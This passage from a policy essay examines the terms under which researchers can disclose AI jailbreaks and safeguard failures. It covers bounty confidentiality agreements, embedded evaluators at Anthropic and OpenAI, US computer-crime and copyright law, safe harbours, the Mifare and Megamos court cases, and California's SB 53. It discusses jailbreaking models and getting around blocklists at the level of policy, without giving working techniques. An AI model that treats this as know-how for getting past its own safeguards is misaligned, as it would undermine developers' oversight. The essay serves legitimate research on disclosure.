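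Who hears about a flaw can therefore depend on whether a researcher reports it before or after agreeing to a bounty's terms. Suppose she finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots. If she reports it to all three before applying to a bounty, they all have the report whatever she signs later. If she signs first, she may need one company's permission to warn the other two. But reporting widely first might lose her the reward, so the bounty creates a bad incentive.

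The companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, which keeps working jailbreaks and dangerous answers away from people who want to build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that reason, but they object that the agreements also cover facts that wouldn't help anyone build one, such as how many jailbreaks a company received and how long it took to fix them. They also want the agreements to let participants tell governments and other affected developers what they find.

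Strict terms may also reduce the number of reports. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its flaws, especially when the company may not pay. One tester quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave was interested in OpenAI's bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market.

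Both companies ask for less secrecy about ordinary security flaws. OpenAI asks people not to publicise such a flaw while it is working on a fix. Anthropic's rules for its public security bounty, dated May 2026, support researchers' right to publish and promise never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the rules set no deadline for it. Anthropic will generally give other people's software projects 30 or 45 days from January 2027, so it could reasonably accept a deadline too.

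Variants of an old jailbreak may still work, which partly justifies the difference between the two sets of terms. But this risk is a much better reason to keep the prompts secret than to hide the jailbreak's existence.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Organisations that test models from inside the developer have obtained better terms than bounty participants. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions of some sensitive findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes this redaction power. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

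Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by seeing the private evidence and publishing their conclusions.

In a November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not show it to the committee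 either, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A company that can't veto a report can therefore still remove much of the evidence for the report's conclusions. But METR could publish its main finding and tell readers how important the missing evidence was, which a bounty participant could not do. METR's report was about the speed of research. Commercial secrecy should be a weaker excuse for cutting a report about a failed safeguard, where the company would be more likely to argue that the details could help attackers.

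OpenAI's terms give it somewhat more control over timing. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A request for delay is reasonable if a safeguard is still broken, but a limit on the length of the delay would make it safer.

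The four organisations also have less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests of model behaviour. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the terms did not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

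One of the most useful terms lets evaluators publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to this for Apollo. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

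Outsiders can't tell from these reports who is right about the scope, but they know about the dispute and can read Apollo's eventual findings with that in mind. Bounty agreements could include the same right at almost no risk, so that a participant could say she had reported a jailbreak and had to keep the details secret.

### Researchers who signed nothing

A researcher who uses an ordinary account has still accepted the developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates those terms. The most likely penalty is losing the account. That can delay a research project, although cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to some of the same models under their own terms. A company could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show what losses the breach had caused.

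Criminal law is a smaller risk than many researchers fear, at least in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they only use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Under this rule, a researcher who types unusual prompts into her own account is probably safe, but she would not be if she broke into the developer's servers to copy a guard model. Opening a new account under a false name after a ban falls somewhere between the two.

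Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind private companies, which can still sue under the Act, and a future administration could withdraw it. It's also unclear whether the policy covers all tests of a model's behaviour. Getting a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent seems to count as finding a security flaw, but getting it to express a political bias may not.

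The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking technical locks also applies to software. An exemption protects good-faith research into security flaws. In 2024 supporters of AI research asked the Copyright Office for another exemption to cover tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice in October.

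The Office agreed that the research was important. It refused the exemption because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies that controlled the platforms, which could close accounts or limit use even if it were granted. The Office also doubted that some common techniques, such as writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards, counted as breaking a digital lock.

The refusal was therefore less damaging to people who test hosted models than it sounds. Someone who sends prompts to a chatbot doesn't normally gain access to its software, so she may not need an exemption. The law is less clear for someone who decodes an encrypted blocklist inside a program on her own computer. That looks more like bypassing an access control, and the exemption for security research may not cover it if the list works as the developer intended. The exemption for filter lists that began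 in 2000 would have fit better, but it has expired. Copyright law may therefore give less protection to a researcher who publishes a blocklist, which is usually harmless, than to one who publishes a working jailbreak.

### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. In its public security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, and reserves the right to decide who has followed them. Researchers must avoid other people's data, make no threats or demands for payment, and do no more than they need to prove the flaw.

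It is unclear whether this promise covers jailbreaks. In the same rules, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but asks people who find one to email it to a separate address with enough detail to reproduce it. A researcher could argue that anyone who does so is following the rules. Anthropic could answer that the promise covers only the software flaws the programme is for. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports the narrower reading, since it applies to "technical vulnerabilities" and all its examples are conventional ones, such as misconfigured systems.

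Other company channels fill part of the gap. In 2025 Anthropic opened a form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and its later programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and refers researchers to its private campaigns. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to provide both a reporting channel and a promise of protection, because the first doesn't guarantee the second.

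Even a clear safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so if a test touches another firm's system, that firm can still act against the researcher. Anthropic promises only to refrain from legal action, so it could still close a researcher's account.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure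 procedure.

That procedure must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. This is close to what critics of the bounties want. But it protects evaluators a company has chosen to give access to, and a stranger with an ordinary account may not qualify. It is also unclear whether someone who has signed a bounty agreement could rely on it.

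### Two computer chips in court

Courts have rarely had to decide whether researchers may publish a weakness, and no well-known ruling concerns an AI safeguard. Two European cases about computer chips, both involving the computer scientist Flavio Garcia, show what a judge might consider.

In 2008 Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the secret algorithm in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in travel cards such as London's Oyster card. The algorithm was weak enough for people to copy cards. The university told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, about the weakness in March, and the researchers planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them, arguing that it owned the copyright in the algorithm and that publication would be irresponsible.

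The court refused in July to block the paper. It rejected the copyright argument and held that freedom of expression protects scientific publication unless a restriction is necessary. It also reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from making and selling a faulty chip, not from an article about the fault. The paper came out in October as planned. Transport operators in London and the Netherlands moved their new cards to stronger chips over the next few years.

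The second case, *Volkswagen v. Garcia* (2013), concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham and worked on the chip with two researchers at Radboud. The three told the chip's manufacturer of their work roughly nine months before they meant to present their paper at a conference, but Volkswagen, which used the chip in millions of cars, learned of it much later. Volkswagen offered to let the researchers publish the paper without the algorithm. They declined, and the company went to the High Court in London.

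Mr Justice Birss barred publication of the algorithm until a full trial. The researchers had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a program sold online for working with car keys. The judge thought the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and the researchers should have realised this. He would have viewed the matter differently if somebody had worked out the algorithm by taking a chip apart. He recognised the value of academic freedom, but gave more weight to the danger that thieves would use the paper to steal cars. He was also unimpressed by the researchers' claim to have disclosed the flaw responsibly.

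After long negotiations, the two sides settled before trial, and the researchers published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The order's two-year delay gave Volkswagen some time, but owners could not download a repair for the chips already in their cars.

The source of the information made a large difference to the courts' decisions. The danger of publication alone doesn't explain why they disagreed, since both teams had given months of notice and both weaknesses were in products that were hard to recall. A researcher who decodes a blocklist from a program she bought, or finds a jailbreak by experimenting with prompts, resembles the Radboud team in 2008. One who publishes a guard model's private rules after receiving them from an unknown person is closer to the researchers in 2013, and could lose in court even if the rules are fairly harmless.

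Volkswagen's late discovery also shows why researchers who find a flaw in a widely used guard model should tell its largest users as well as its maker. A supplier may not pass a report on to the companies that use its product, which may then learn of the flaw just before publication, when going to court seems to be their only option.

Both rulings were preliminary, and neither binds an American court. American judges are generally more reluctant to forbid publication in advance, though they often enforce a confidentiality agreement a researcher has freely signed.

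### What developers have to publish

The law requires AI developers to publish some information about their safeguards, but little about particular failures. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

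Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a sensible rule, and evaluators could ask for it in their own contracts. The rule doesn't automatically cover a report like METR's, which an outside organisation wrote and California did not require.

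Under the EU code, companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. But the EU's AI Office generally receives the full documents, so at least one outside body can check whether the omissions are justified.

Neither set of rules requires a company to announce each jailbreak it learns about or how long the fix took. SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers actual harm, stolen models and loss of control. A researcher's private report of a jailbreak that nobody has misused would not normally qualify. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might therefore violate it by advertising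 its safeguards against biological weapons as unbroken while knowing of a universal jailbreak that defeated them.

SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks from warning the authorities about such a danger. This protection doesn't cover bounty participants, who are not employees, even if they find an equally dangerous flaw. Unless the bounty agreement allows disclosure to governments, a participant would need the company's consent or a lawyer's advice before reporting the flaw to a government.
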